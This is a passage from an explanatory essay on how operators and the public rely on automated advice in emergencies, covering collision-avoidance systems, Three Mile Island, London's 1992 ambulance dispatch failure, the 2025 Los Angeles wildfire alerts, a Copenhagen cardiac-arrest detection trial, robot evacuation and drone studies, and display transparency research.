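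ACAS X can avoid needless alerts by waiting when the danger is likely to resolve itself and there is still time to act, but its advisories are harder to explain than those of TCAS. An investigator can describe a TCAS advisory in terms of a time threshold and a predicted separation. With ACAS X, the investigator can retrieve the expected costs calculated for climbing and waiting, but each one summarises a huge number of possible futures and depends on the penalties the engineers chose. Telling a pilot that climbing had the lowest expected cost is therefore accurate but gives the pilot little to check.

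### Why pilots comply without checking

Pilots have no time to check an advisory from either system. With about 35 seconds to closest approach, a pilot who spent 15 seconds evaluating the advice would have used more than 40 percent of the time available. The pilot would also have little to check it against. Neither crew at Überlingen could judge the other aircraft's altitude or path by eye at night, and a pilot at Yaizu judged wrongly despite excellent visibility.

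The case for following an advisory is stronger because the other crew may be following the opposite one, which is part of what makes the advisory safe. A pilot who improvises can undo the other crew's correct response. In EUROCONTROL's data, only one aircraft receives an advisory in 80 percent of encounters between aircraft with TCAS, but a pilot cannot tell from the cockpit whether the other crew has received one.

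The drawback of this policy is that pilots rely too much on the advisory when it is wrong. TCAS depends on the altitudes that both aircraft report, so a false altitude could produce a dangerous instruction. Pilots may refuse an advisory that would clearly endanger the aircraft, but they could rarely detect a subtler error. Engineers therefore have to do most of the checking, both before the system enters service and afterwards, when they review recorded encounters. A controller who receives a proposed solution several minutes ahead has more time to question it.

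### Where ACAS X stands in 2026

Airlines may use ACAS X in Europe but do not have to. International standards have covered ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, since November 2022. In February 2025, the European Union (2025) published a regulation requiring turbine aeroplanes above 5,700 kilograms or with more than 19 passenger seats to carry either TCAS version 7.1 or ACAS Xa. Operations with ACAS Xa became possible that March. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, Europe's air traffic research partnership, had expected airlines to begin adopting it voluntarily between 2020 and 2023.

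A midair collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025 renewed the debate. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (June 2026) reported that U.S. lawmakers were still negotiating whether to require either ACAS X or equipment that receives other aircraft's position broadcasts, or both. One bill would have the FAA draw up a plan for widespread adoption of ACAS X, including the research and testing still needed to certify it.

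## Failures in dispatch rooms, control rooms and public warning systems

Pilots who misunderstand their automation usually find out from the way the aircraft moves. Operators in a control room or dispatch centre often can't, because the valve, ambulance or phone is somewhere else and they know its state only from a screen. If the screen is wrong, they may not find out for hours, or until the public starts calling.

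### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania correctly opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) investigated the accident.

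The control room had an indicator light for this valve, but the President's Commission found that it showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. According to the Commission, engineers had added the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. The light could not reveal a repeat of that fault, but a sensor on the valve itself could have.

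More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the minor ones. They had to work out which alarms signalled causes and which signalled consequences while the plant's condition kept changing. They wrongly concluded that the cooling system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

The President's Commission rejected other investigators' conclusion that operator error was the fundamental cause, though it agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The operators' training had left them unprepared, and nobody had taught them specifically about the danger of water in the core getting hot enough to boil. The light helps explain why they did not suspect the valve at first, but their training better explains why they went on misreading the other instruments.

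### London's ambulances, 1992

In October 1992, dispatchers at the London Ambulance Service had a false picture of their whole fleet. The service had bought a system that tracked each vehicle by radio and proposed which one to send. Crews pressed buttons on a terminal in the cab to report their status, such as whether they were free. The South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) concluded that the system needed near-perfect information and did not get it. Radio coverage had black spots, and the channels jammed when many crews logged on at once. Some crews forgot to press the buttons during a difficult job or took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. Sometimes the status on a crew's terminal differed from the status on the dispatcher's screen.

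Staff had coped with these errors for months by using the system semi-manually. Each of London's three divisions had an allocator, who chose the ambulance and worked with a radio operator and a dispatcher. They had paper copies of every call and could correct a vehicle's status or override the computer's choice.

At 7 a.m. on 26 October, managers put the full system into use and removed most of these safeguards. Staff lost the paper records and moved to new positions in a rearranged room, with allocators separated from radio operators. They now covered all of London and could send only the vehicles the computer proposed.

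The system was lightly loaded at first, and staff kept up with the errors. As the number of incidents grew, the errors began to feed on themselves:

1. The computer has the wrong position or status for some vehicles, so it sends an ambulance that isn't the closest, or sends several to one incident.
2. It treats some free ambulances as busy and proposes others farther away. The calculation also takes longer as the distances grow.
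3. Mismatches generate exception messages, which staff have to resolve one by one. Unresolved messages generate more messages, slow the computer and push older ones off the top of the screen.
4. Patients wait longer and ring again to ask where the ambulance is, so new callers wait longer for an answer.
5. Frustrated crews may press the status buttons in the wrong order or take a different vehicle.
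6. The computer now has the wrong position or status for more vehicles, and the cycle repeats.

Attempts to relieve the pressure made errors harder to correct. At one stage, staff cleared the queue of exception messages to speed up the computer, which probably left more incidents without an ambulance. Managers also asked for minimal use of voice radio. More assignments then reached crews as data, but staff and crews could no longer sort out the wrong ones by talking.

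The dispatchers overrelied on the system's advice, although the inquiry found that staff had no confidence in the system and expected it to fail. They followed its proposals because managers had left them no alternative, so training them to be more sceptical would not have helped.

Managers had repeatedly blamed crews for deliberately misusing the system. The inquiry found no direct evidence of this and thought it could have been at most one of many causes. It recommended that automation assist human allocators rather than replace them until the location and status data were almost completely accurate.

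On those two days the computer did what its designers had intended. It crashed shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, after a programming error had used up its memory over three weeks, and the backup failed to take over. By then staff had returned to the semi-manual method. They listened to the voice tapes to make sure they had lost no calls, then switched to paper. There were few calls at that hour, and the crash caused little disruption. Staff also know to stop using a system when its screen goes blank, whereas they may keep relying on one that shows false information.

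### Delays and deaths in London

The average wait for staff to answer an emergency call peaked at about ten minutes on 26 October, and the share of ambulances arriving within 15 minutes fell well below the month's average on both days.

Most of the extra demand during the breakdown was a result of the failure itself. Tech Monitor reported 600 calls above the usual 2,300, but once the South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry adjusted for repeat calls, the number was only 6 percent above average. The ambulances also carried fewer patients than on an average October day. Officials had at first blamed unusual events, and in Hansard (1992), the record of Parliament, the health secretary attributed the breakdown to "exceptional circumstances".

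It is disputed whether anyone died because of the delays. Union representatives said at the time that several people had died as a result. The Independent reported that the service had given evidence at more than 20 coroners' courts since the breakdown, but an ambulance service can give evidence about a death it did not cause. According to the inquiry, no coroner's court had concluded that a late ambulance caused a death. It is often impossible to say whether a patient would have survived if help had come sooner, so the lack of such a finding doesn't prove the delays were harmless.

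### Los Angeles, 2025: a local warning sent to a whole county

On 9 January 2025, nearly 10 million people in Los Angeles County were the intended audience, as far as the mobile networks could tell, for an evacuation warning about the Kenneth Fire. It was meant for a small area in and around the San Fernando Valley. Los Angeles County (2025) described the normal path of such a warning in a letter to Congress:

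1. Planners divide the county into named zones in advance and store them in Genasys EVAC, a mapping program.
2. Firefighters tell the incident commanders which zones are in danger.
3. A county representative at the command post passes the commanders' request to the emergency operations centre.
4. Staff there select the zones in a second program, Genasys ALERT, and write the message.
5. The program sends the message and an outline of the target area to a federal gateway called IPAWS, which passes them to the mobile networks.
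6. The networks broadcast the warning to phones in that area.

The staff selected the correct area, but its outline did not reach the federal Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), and the warning went to the whole county at 3:56 p.m. The county was not aware of anything unusual on the staff's screens while they wrote and sent it. They discovered the error only when the public received the warning.

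Officials cancelled the Kenneth Fire alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction 20 minutes later, according to *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025), a summary of a congressional report. The summary also criticises the original alert for being vague about location. People far from the fire had little way to tell from the message that it wasn't meant for them.

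The three accounts of the cause differ. In its April letter, the county relayed Genasys's finding that the problem came from version 2 of the program's user interface, and added that the company could not reproduce it. Garcia's report in May called it a software failure. It said Genasys believed a network disruption had stopped the outline from uploading, and that the program had failed to warn staff that the outline was missing. Genasys replied that this "wasn't a software failure" but a breakdown in connectivity during a crisis.

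The network may well have lost the outline, but that does not explain why the program sent the warning without it. The program could have stopped and prompted the operator when the target area was missing, but it sent the warning to the largest possible area without notifying anyone of the problem. Genasys responded by changing the software to check the targeting data before sending an alert, which supports Garcia's description. The original trigger is still uncertain because nobody has reproduced the error.

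The program now also warns staff when an alert is about to go county-wide. The warning would help only if the program checks the area that IPAWS has received, because a check of the area the operator selected would have found nothing wrong on 9 January.

Phones also kept receiving old warnings over the following days. Staff checked Genasys and IPAWS and found no active alerts. In an internal email published in 6abc's *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion*, an official wrote that all efforts to stop the messages had failed. The county at first suspected mobile phone towers that were regaining power. Garcia's report instead attributed the messages to overloaded networks, messages without unique identifiers and alerts set to last too long. As with the valve at Three Mile Island, the screens showed that operators had given the right command, but not whether it had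 worked.

Genasys says its software cut the average time between an evacuation request and the alert to 6 minutes, down from 40–60 minutes in earlier fires. If so, the program had a large benefit as well as a serious fault. The company's statement doesn't explain how it calculated these times, or how it estimated that the faster alerts likely saved hundreds of lives.

### The late orders for west Altadena

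Two nights earlier, the Eaton Fire had burned into Altadena. Residents west of Lake Avenue received no evacuation order until 3:25 a.m. on 8 January, and all but one of the fire's 19 deaths occurred there, according to LAist. Los Angeles County's summary of its review shows that commanders did not ask the alert staff to send anything between 1:12 and 3:00 a.m., so the software did not cause the delay.

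The times below come from that summary and from Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026).

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:45 p.m. | High winds ground all firefighting aircraft |
| 7:26 p.m. | First evacuation orders, for areas east of Lake Avenue |
| 10:50 p.m. | First emergency calls reporting fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 12:55 a.m. | First confirmed building fire west of Lake Avenue |
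| 2:18 a.m. | Crew reports by radio that the fire is moving west, and commanders begin choosing zones |
| 3:00 a.m. | Commanders pass the zones to the alert staff |
| 3:25 a.m. | Evacuation orders go out for 13 zones west of Lake Avenue |
| 5:13 a.m. | Main fire front is west of Lake Avenue |

Of the 67 minutes between the radio report and the orders, commanders took about 42 to choose the zones and pass them on. Staff took the other 25 to prepare and send the orders, so even a program that sent alerts instantly could have saved no more than that.

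Citygate concluded that the commanders could not reasonably have acted sooner. It was dark, no aircraft could show them where the fire was, and between 1 and 2 a.m. crews were dealing with about 30 separate building fires. A satellite programme was producing heat maps of the fire every 15 to 45 minutes, but the commanders did not have them.

The Los Angeles Times' *Officials not told to evacuate west Altadena until hours after flames arrived* (2025) gives reason to doubt that conclusion. It found that the team relaying radio messages to the commanders had received at least half a dozen reports of fire in west Altadena hours before the orders. The orders did go out before the main fire front crossed Lake Avenue, as Citygate also stresses, but wind-blown embers and fallen power lines can start fires well ahead of the front, and a building west of the avenue was burning two and a half hours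 before the orders.

Another dispute is about a phone call shortly before midnight. Fire department staff in the field recalled suggesting that commanders evacuate the foothills all the way across Altadena, but the commanders did not recall this. Citygate found text messages, sent just after the call, that named only two zones in Sierra Madre, on the other side of the fire, and concluded that the call had been about that area. McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), an amendment to the county's main review, says only that the texts do not confirm the wider suggestion. This reading is safer, because two short texts can't show everything discussed in a six-minute call.

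The texts also suggest that the operations chief did not know about an existing evacuation order. At 11:30 p.m., the chief asked for both zones to be evacuated, though they had been under an order since 11:08. *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations* (Nicchitta, 2026) reports that the fire department has since added the zone maps to its crews' tablet software.

Limited staffing and unclear authority also contributed. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) found contradictory policies on who could decide to evacuate an area, and an emergency management office with only 37 full-time employees. Only four of the office's staff had training on Genasys when the fires began, according to WBHM's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources*.

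Whenever the fire department orders a zone to evacuate, it now also issues a warning for the adjacent zones. This may be the most useful change, and it requires no new technology. By 9 p.m., commanders had ordered the zones immediately east of Lake Avenue to evacuate. Under this rule, the zones across the avenue would have received a warning at about the same time, more than six hours before their evacuation order. The rule would not have prevented the Kenneth Fire alert error, in which the software sent the alert to the wrong people after staff had made the right decision.

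### Who investigates

An independent agency has a duty to investigate serious airline accidents, and flight recorders preserve much of what the automation did. Nuclear plants have a national regulator. No standing agency with a similar duty investigated the London or Los Angeles failures, so each inquiry depended on whoever chose to commission it.

The authority that commissioned the London inquiry was also responsible for overseeing the ambulance service, but the report was still critical and unusually detailed. In Los Angeles, McChrystal Group described its review as neither an investigation nor a critique, and FireRescue1 pointed out that the review did not explain the delay in west Altadena. Citygate investigated the delay using phone records and 14 interviews, but it worked for the county's lawyers, at the request of the fire department whose decisions it was judging. In examining the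 Kenneth Fire alert, Garcia's office relied on written answers from the county, the federal agencies and Genasys.

This gap is probably due partly to how emergency services are organised. Airlines in many countries fly the same few types of aircraft, so one investigation can prevent accidents elsewhere. International rules also require countries to investigate. Dispatch and warning are mostly local, and each agency buys and configures its own software. The harm is also harder to recognise than in a plane crash, because a patient who dies after a slow ambulance response might have died anyway.

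Federal oversight of alert software is also incomplete. In a report, Garcia found that five years after Congress ordered improvements, the agency that runs IPAWS had not fully set up certification for outside software companies. Garcia also asked the Federal Communications Commission to set standards for the reliability, accuracy and speed of phone alerts.

Without independent investigators, the public often has to rely on the organisation that made the mistake to explain it. After ShakeAlert, the US government's automated earthquake warning system, issued a false alert, the department responsible for it called the cause "purely technical", according to a news report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin. Another warning centre could not use that description to work out what to check in its own system. If an AI system misjudged an emergency call, others could learn just as little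 from the mistake unless the service using it kept the call, the recommendation and the dispatcher's response, and let outsiders examine them.

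## Trials of automated advice in emergencies

From September 2018 to December 2019, Copenhagen's ambulance service logged when a machine-learning program suspected a cardiac arrest during an emergency call, whether the dispatcher saw an alert, how the dispatcher responded, and whether the patient's heart had stopped. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial that used these records.

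### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

When a person's heart stops, a bystander who presses on the chest can keep some blood flowing until an ambulance arrives. Many callers start only when a dispatcher tells them to, so the dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest by phone. Recognising it is difficult partly because the patient may still gasp, which a caller can mistake for breathing.

The program converts the conversation to text and recalculates the probability of a cardiac arrest every second from everything said so far. If the probability passes a set threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they were to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the alert came with no explanation.

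The program processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were cardiac arrests that counted towards the comparison.

| Measure | Program | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly ruled out | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The last row looks poor because cardiac arrests are rare. The program wrongly flagged 2.6 percent of the other 168,000 calls, or about 4,400, and correctly flagged about 940 arrests. It had performed similarly in an earlier test on 108,607 calls. According to *Machine learning tool to recognise cardiac arrest in emergency calls*, it also recognised arrests faster than dispatchers in that test, with a median time of 44 seconds compared with 54.

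The trial included only calls that the program flagged. For each one, a computer randomly showed or hid the alert. Blomberg and colleagues then excluded the false alarms and some other calls, such as repeat calls about the same incident, which left 654 cardiac arrests.

Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1 percent) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 percent) when they did not. The difference was not statistically significant, but the counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit.

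The alerts did not make dispatchers faster either. On average they recognised the arrest 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden alert would have appeared. They gave instructions for chest compressions in 65 percent of calls with alerts and 62 percent of calls without, also not a significant difference.

### Why a capable program did not help much

The trial's design partly explains this result. Blomberg and colleagues chose a sample size that could detect a gap of 10 percentage points, because the program had beaten dispatchers by about that much in the earlier test. But that test covered all cardiac arrests, including those the program missed. Among the arrests it flagged, dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5 percent, so the alerts could have added at most 9.5 points. Seeing alerts may also have made dispatchers better at recognising arrests without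 them, which would have narrowed the gap further.

Dispatchers were no faster, even though the alerts gave them a head start of about 20 seconds. They seem to have waited for their own evidence.

False alarms are a likely reason. In the group that saw alerts, 82 percent of the alerts were false, so dispatchers had good grounds to doubt any one of them. But missing a cardiac arrest is much worse than sending an unnecessary ambulance. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full cardiac arrest response. That is about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest recognised, and a 2.7 percent increase in the total ambulances sent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances a service can spare.

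Blomberg and colleagues wrote that they should have trained the dispatchers more, and that the program needs to raise fewer false alarms. Training alone might make dispatchers accept more false alerts as well as more correct ones. Showing dispatchers which of the caller's words had raised the probability could also help, because they could then ask about those words, but the trial did not test this.

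The 22 arrests that dispatchers missed despite a correct alert are examples of underreliance. The trial could have measured overreliance by comparing how often dispatchers sent a full response after false alerts they saw and after false alerts they did not see, but Blomberg and colleagues reported this rate only for both groups combined.

The program processed only about three-quarters of the calls because its servers were too small for the load. A dispatcher who saw no alert could not tell whether the program had found nothing suspicious or had not processed the call.

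A later review of research on recognising cardiac arrest by phone found no other randomised trial of such alerts. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review, reports that emergency services around the world have introduced AI-assisted dispatch, phone apps that summon nearby volunteers, and drones that deliver defibrillators. It attributes better survival to the three technologies combined, so that claim is not evidence that alerts help dispatchers.

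### Following a robot out of a building

The Copenhagen dispatchers made little use of a program that recognised more cardiac arrests than they did. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a staged fire at Georgia Tech in which people did nearly the opposite, following a robot they had good reason to doubt.

The main experiment had 26 participants, who did not know there would be an emergency. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each person to a conference room to fill in a survey. It took 13 of them there efficiently, but with the other 13 it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building.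 All 26 followed the robot, although they could also have left through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

The researchers then ran three follow-up conditions with 16 more people. The robot broke down on the way to the conference room, stayed immobile, or gave plainly wrong directions during the emergency, pointing to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Eleven of the 16 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three used the marked exit. These counts come from subtracting the results for the first 26 participants from the totals for all 42, which Robinette gave in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016). Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports that participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed its directions to the dark room.

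The main experiment shows that people will follow an adviser with a bad record, but not that they will accept bad advice. Following the robot was a reasonable choice because the back exit was real and the smoke was in the hallway that led to the entrance. Only the directions to the dark room were clearly wrong, and just six people received them.

### Did participants think they were safe?

People who know they are in an experiment may assume that nobody will let them come to harm. *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers, gives some support for this objection. Participants rated the emergency as unrealistic, although they also reported more confusion. Most missed the exit sign because they were focused on the robot. Wagner acknowledges in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021)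 that researchers cannot be sure their data are valid if the emergency does not convince people.

But feeling safe cannot be the whole explanation, because participants in online simulations were in no danger and were still less willing to follow a robot that had made mistakes. In one simulation that Wagner describes, 75 percent followed a robot that offered to lead them all the way to an exit. The share fell to 60 percent if the robot had made an earlier mistake, and to 45 percent if it had made none but a crowd was running the other way. With both an earlier mistake and a crowd, it was below 12 percent. Participants who saw the crowd could compare the robot's guidance with the direction other people were running, which nobody in the Georgia Tech hallway could do. Standing next to a physical robot may also create social pressure that a simulation does not.

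Wagner's slides describe a study by Booth and colleagues (2017) in which the students did not know they were in an experiment. A robot asked them to let it into their secure dormitory, and 80 percent opened the door when it gave an excuse. Fifteen students said afterwards that they had considered whether it was carrying a bomb, but 13 of them had let it in. This is good evidence that people defer to robots outside the laboratory, but the study did not test whether they would follow a robot's directions in a fire.

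*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning the 112 participants. About 95 percent followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), by the same researchers, describes a condition in which two of 14 people did not follow the robot. The robot there led people to a real exit with a clear sign, so the result makes the Georgia Tech finding on compliance more credible but does not show whether people would notice bad directions.

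The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes Robinette and colleagues' conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. Their results cast doubt on whether an indication would be enough. An experimenter told some participants that the robot had broken down, and people still followed it in the emergency a few minutes later. A warning during the emergency might work better.

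Other messages could make overtrust worse. In online experiments, Wagner and colleagues found that a robot could regain people's trust after a mistake by apologising or promising to do better, if it did so at the right time. A promise raises compliance without giving the person any evidence about where the exit is. The researchers also tried the message "The other exit is blocked", which someone could check. Some designers now prefer robots that keep out of evacuees' way to robots that guide them, and *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust as one reason.

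### Explaining what several drones are doing

Search-and-rescue drones can give their operators much more to check than a pointing robot can. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied how much explanation an operator can use while supervising several drones. Each drone in their system makes some decisions itself, such as flying lower and slower in mist, or stopping its search to follow someone it has spotted.

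The researchers first showed recorded missions to 26 students familiar with drones. When several events happened at once, 83 percent could not understand or verify them all. Several students asked for shorter messages, and one suggested enlarging or highlighting the drone's camera view when something happened. Firefighters in an earlier study had similarly wanted to give a detected victim their full attention.

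Agrawal and Cleland-Huang redesigned the display accordingly. A short label beside each drone on the map now showed both the event and the drone's response to it, such as flying lower because of mist. A larger box with reasons and video frames appeared only when the drone's confidence in its decision was low. An icon blinked if a drone needed a person to take control.

The researchers tested the new display with 78 online workers, who each watched one video of about 90 seconds, and seven people with drone experience, who watched all five videos. They froze each video after a drone had explained its behaviour, then asked the viewers what was happening. Some videos included a false detection, such as an object that a drone had mistaken for a person.

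Two of the videos showed the same two events, a real person and mist that wasn't there. With short explanations, 64 percent of the online workers understood both drones' actions, compared with 48 percent with detailed ones. If the five groups were about the same size, each had around 16 people, so the difference is only two or three people. But the comments also suggest that short explanations work better. The most common complaint was that things happened too fast, and one expert had time to read the details for only one drone.

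Viewers were poor at noticing false detections. When a single drone wrongly reported a person, online workers correctly answered an average of 23 percent of the questions about the mission, compared with 62.5 percent when a single drone correctly reported mist. Five of the seven experts also believed the person was there.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded that the explanations had worsened automation bias, the tendency to accept what the drone reported. Their experiment cannot show this, because it had no comparison group that saw no explanation. The two videos also showed different events, and a person on the ground may be harder to judge than mist.

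The study shows that access to the evidence was not enough for people to check the drones' reports reliably. In the video with the imaginary person, 81 percent of online workers looked at the drone's video feed or said they wanted to, but many found it hard to make out objects in it. When two drones reported events at once, only about 20 percent looked at both feeds. All seven experts who saw the short explanations confirmed the real person, but only two noticed that the other drone was wrong about the mist.

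The researchers recommend limiting an explanation to about four pieces of information and prioritizing decisions that could endanger the mission. One expert had also found the weather alerts confusing and unimportant. The redesign bases the length of a drone's explanation on its confidence, which is a weakness because operators most need help catching confident errors. The drone that reported the false mist was highly confident, so it gave only a short explanation.

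Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also suggest that explanations should prompt the operator to inspect the video, which they expect to work better than a confidence score. They have not tested this, and the participants in their study watched recordings and could not intervene.

### What forecasters need from AI guidance

Weather forecasters often have more time than a drone operator and more sources to compare. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), for example, has both a conventional model and AIFS, a model trained on past weather data. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS scores better overall than the conventional model, but that forecasters also want reliable predictions of particular weather events, physically plausible output and patterns they recognise.

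To meet this need, the paper presents case studies, including a snowstorm on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025 that was unlike anything in the training data. AIFS predicted it ten days ahead, earlier than the conventional model. But a forecaster cannot judge from one success how often AIFS predicts a rare storm that never arrives. Plausibility is also a limited test, since a realistic-looking forecast can still put the storm in the wrong place.

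The US National Weather Service uses AI to translate its forecasts and warnings. *From Binary to Bilingual* (2025), an account of that programme, says trust is influenced by users' past experience with the technology, the developer's reputation, and the developer's openness about how it made the tool. These influences all concern the tool in general, but a forecaster about to issue a translated warning has to judge that particular text, which requires reading the language or asking someone who does.

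Emergency managers have to decide whether to act before a disaster is certain. *Artificial Intelligence for Prediction of Climate Extremes* (2023) argues that AI forecasts are not trusted enough for such decisions because their predictions are unexplained, researchers have exaggerated their accuracy, and others often cannot reproduce the data processing. It recommends studying the physical causes behind a prediction and publishing the code and the model. Other scientists can use published code to find faults in advance, but it is of little use to a manager who has to decide within hours.

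*Pixels and Predictions* (2024), which tested an early OpenAI model on weather images, cautions that forecasters, too, have little time to vet a language model's output when issuing a warning. Models have improved greatly since then, but forecasters must still issue tornado warnings just as quickly.

People may now ask a language model whether a storm threatens them. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) compares such guidance with real National Weather Service alerts, using a system the paper's author built. The study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether people would believe a wrong answer or look up the official alert.

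These works describe what would make AI guidance more trustworthy or more trusted, but none measured whether a forecaster or emergency manager could catch a wrong forecast.

### Who could check the advice

Almost everyone in these cases had some way to check the machine, but the checks differed in how easy they were to use.

| Person | Available check | Difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen dispatcher | Questioning the caller | Takes time during an arrest | Alerts brought no significant improvement |
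| Evacuee at Georgia Tech | Exit signs and memory of the way in | Smoke, and attention fixed on the robot | 37 of 42 followed the robot |
| Viewer of one drone's false detection | The drone's video | Objects hard to make out | Five of seven experts accepted it |
| Viewer of two drones' reports | Two video feeds | Too little time for both | About 20% of online workers looked at both |
| Weather forecaster | Other models and observations | Deadline for a warning | Not measured |

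The dispatchers had the best check because they could question the caller, which was already their job, and the answers could give them information that the program did not yet have. The drone's video was a less independent check, because the drone had misidentified the object from the same footage. A person watching it might see that the object was not a human being, but poor footage can mislead both the person and the drone.

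A good check can also lead people to discount good advice, as the Copenhagen dispatchers may have done when they waited to hear more from the caller. But the dispatchers were trained and had seen many false alerts, while the evacuees were mostly students seeing the robot for the first time. Experience could explain some of the difference in how readily the two groups followed automated advice.

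## What a transparent display shows, and what it does for operators

Designers can make automated advice easier to check by increasing the system's *transparency*, the degree to which it shows the operator what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Researchers usually test transparency by giving people similar advice on a sparse display and on a fuller one, then comparing their decisions.

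### Three levels of information

Many of these displays follow situation awareness-based agent transparency, a model that Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. Its three levels correspond to perceiving, understanding and anticipating, which together make up situation awareness. Suppose a drone is searching for a missing hiker near a wildfire, and its software reroutes it around smoke.

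| Level | What the display shows | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What the system is doing | Drone 3 is flying to the ridge by the eastern route | Whether it is going to the right place |
| 2. Why | A satellite image from 2:05 p.m. shows smoke on the direct route | Whether the smoke is still there |
| 3. What it expects, and how sure it is | Arrival at 2:32 p.m. with 30 percent battery, and an 80 percent chance of avoiding smoke | Whether it will arrive soon enough, with enough battery to return |

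If the wind clears the smoke at 2:15, only the reason and its timestamp would suggest that the detour is now unnecessary. If the satellite image missed a second patch of smoke on the eastern route, all three levels would be consistent but wrong, and the operator would need another source, such as a firefighter's radio report.

### Information the levels leave out

The three levels describe the machine and its task. In 2013 Lyons proposed that a robot should also show the information it has about the person working with it. Information about the robot includes its purpose, its task, how it makes decisions and what it detects around it. Information about the operator might include the robot's estimate of their workload. For example, the drone's software might have changed the route without asking because it rated the operator as overloaded. An operator who could see that rating could correct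 it.

Zou and Borst (2026) point out in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* that the levels also include little information about how an algorithm reached its answer. The paper distinguishes operational transparency, which covers a system's plans and their effect on the traffic, from engineering transparency, which covers the algorithm's inner workings. For the rerouted drone, operational information would include the new route and how close it comes to other aircraft. Engineering information might include the other routes the algorithm searched and why it discarded them.

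Zou and Borst add domain transparency, which shows the limits that physics and regulations place on any solution. For example, a display could draw an ellipse on the map to show how far the drone can fly on its remaining battery, and any route that left the ellipse would be too long. An operator could use this to judge a route without knowing anything about the algorithm.

They designed 20 such pieces of information for a system that manages drone traffic around airports, and surveyed air traffic controllers and drone experts about them. The respondents considered transparency essential, especially when the automation failed. In normal operations, they generally preferred operational information to engineering information. They also sorted the 20 items into groups that closely matched the proposed categories, which is good evidence that the categories make sense to the people who would use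 them. But a survey of preferences can't show which information would help someone notice a bad route.

### Choosing a vehicle on imperfect advice

In the main experiments on that question, people supervise uncrewed vehicles. In 2016 Mercado and colleagues tested displays for planning missions with air, ground and sea vehicles. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports that fuller displays led to more accurate use of the advice and higher trust, without increasing decision time or workload.

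Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft ran their own experiment at the University of Western Australia with 131 students. On each of 200 missions, a program called the Recommender advised which of two vehicles to send, and the student had up to 25 seconds to accept the advice or choose the other vehicle. The right choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Each mission weighted these factors differently, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's scores. The advice was right 75 percent of the time.

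Suppose travel time counts for 80 percent of the choice. Vehicle 1 would take 12 minutes and vehicle 2 would take 14, but rain on vehicle 1's route adds 4 minutes, so vehicle 2 is better. If the program doesn't account for the rain, it recommends vehicle 1.

The sparse display showed how much weight the program had given each quality. The fuller one also showed which vehicle the program rated better on each quality, and a bar for each score with symbols for the conditions the program had counted. In the example, vehicle 1's bar would read 12, with no rain symbol above it. A student could catch the mistake by comparing the bar with the map, which still showed the rain symbol. But the student would have to notice that a symbol was missing from the bar, and the MD-88 crew had overlooked a similar cue, a blank window.

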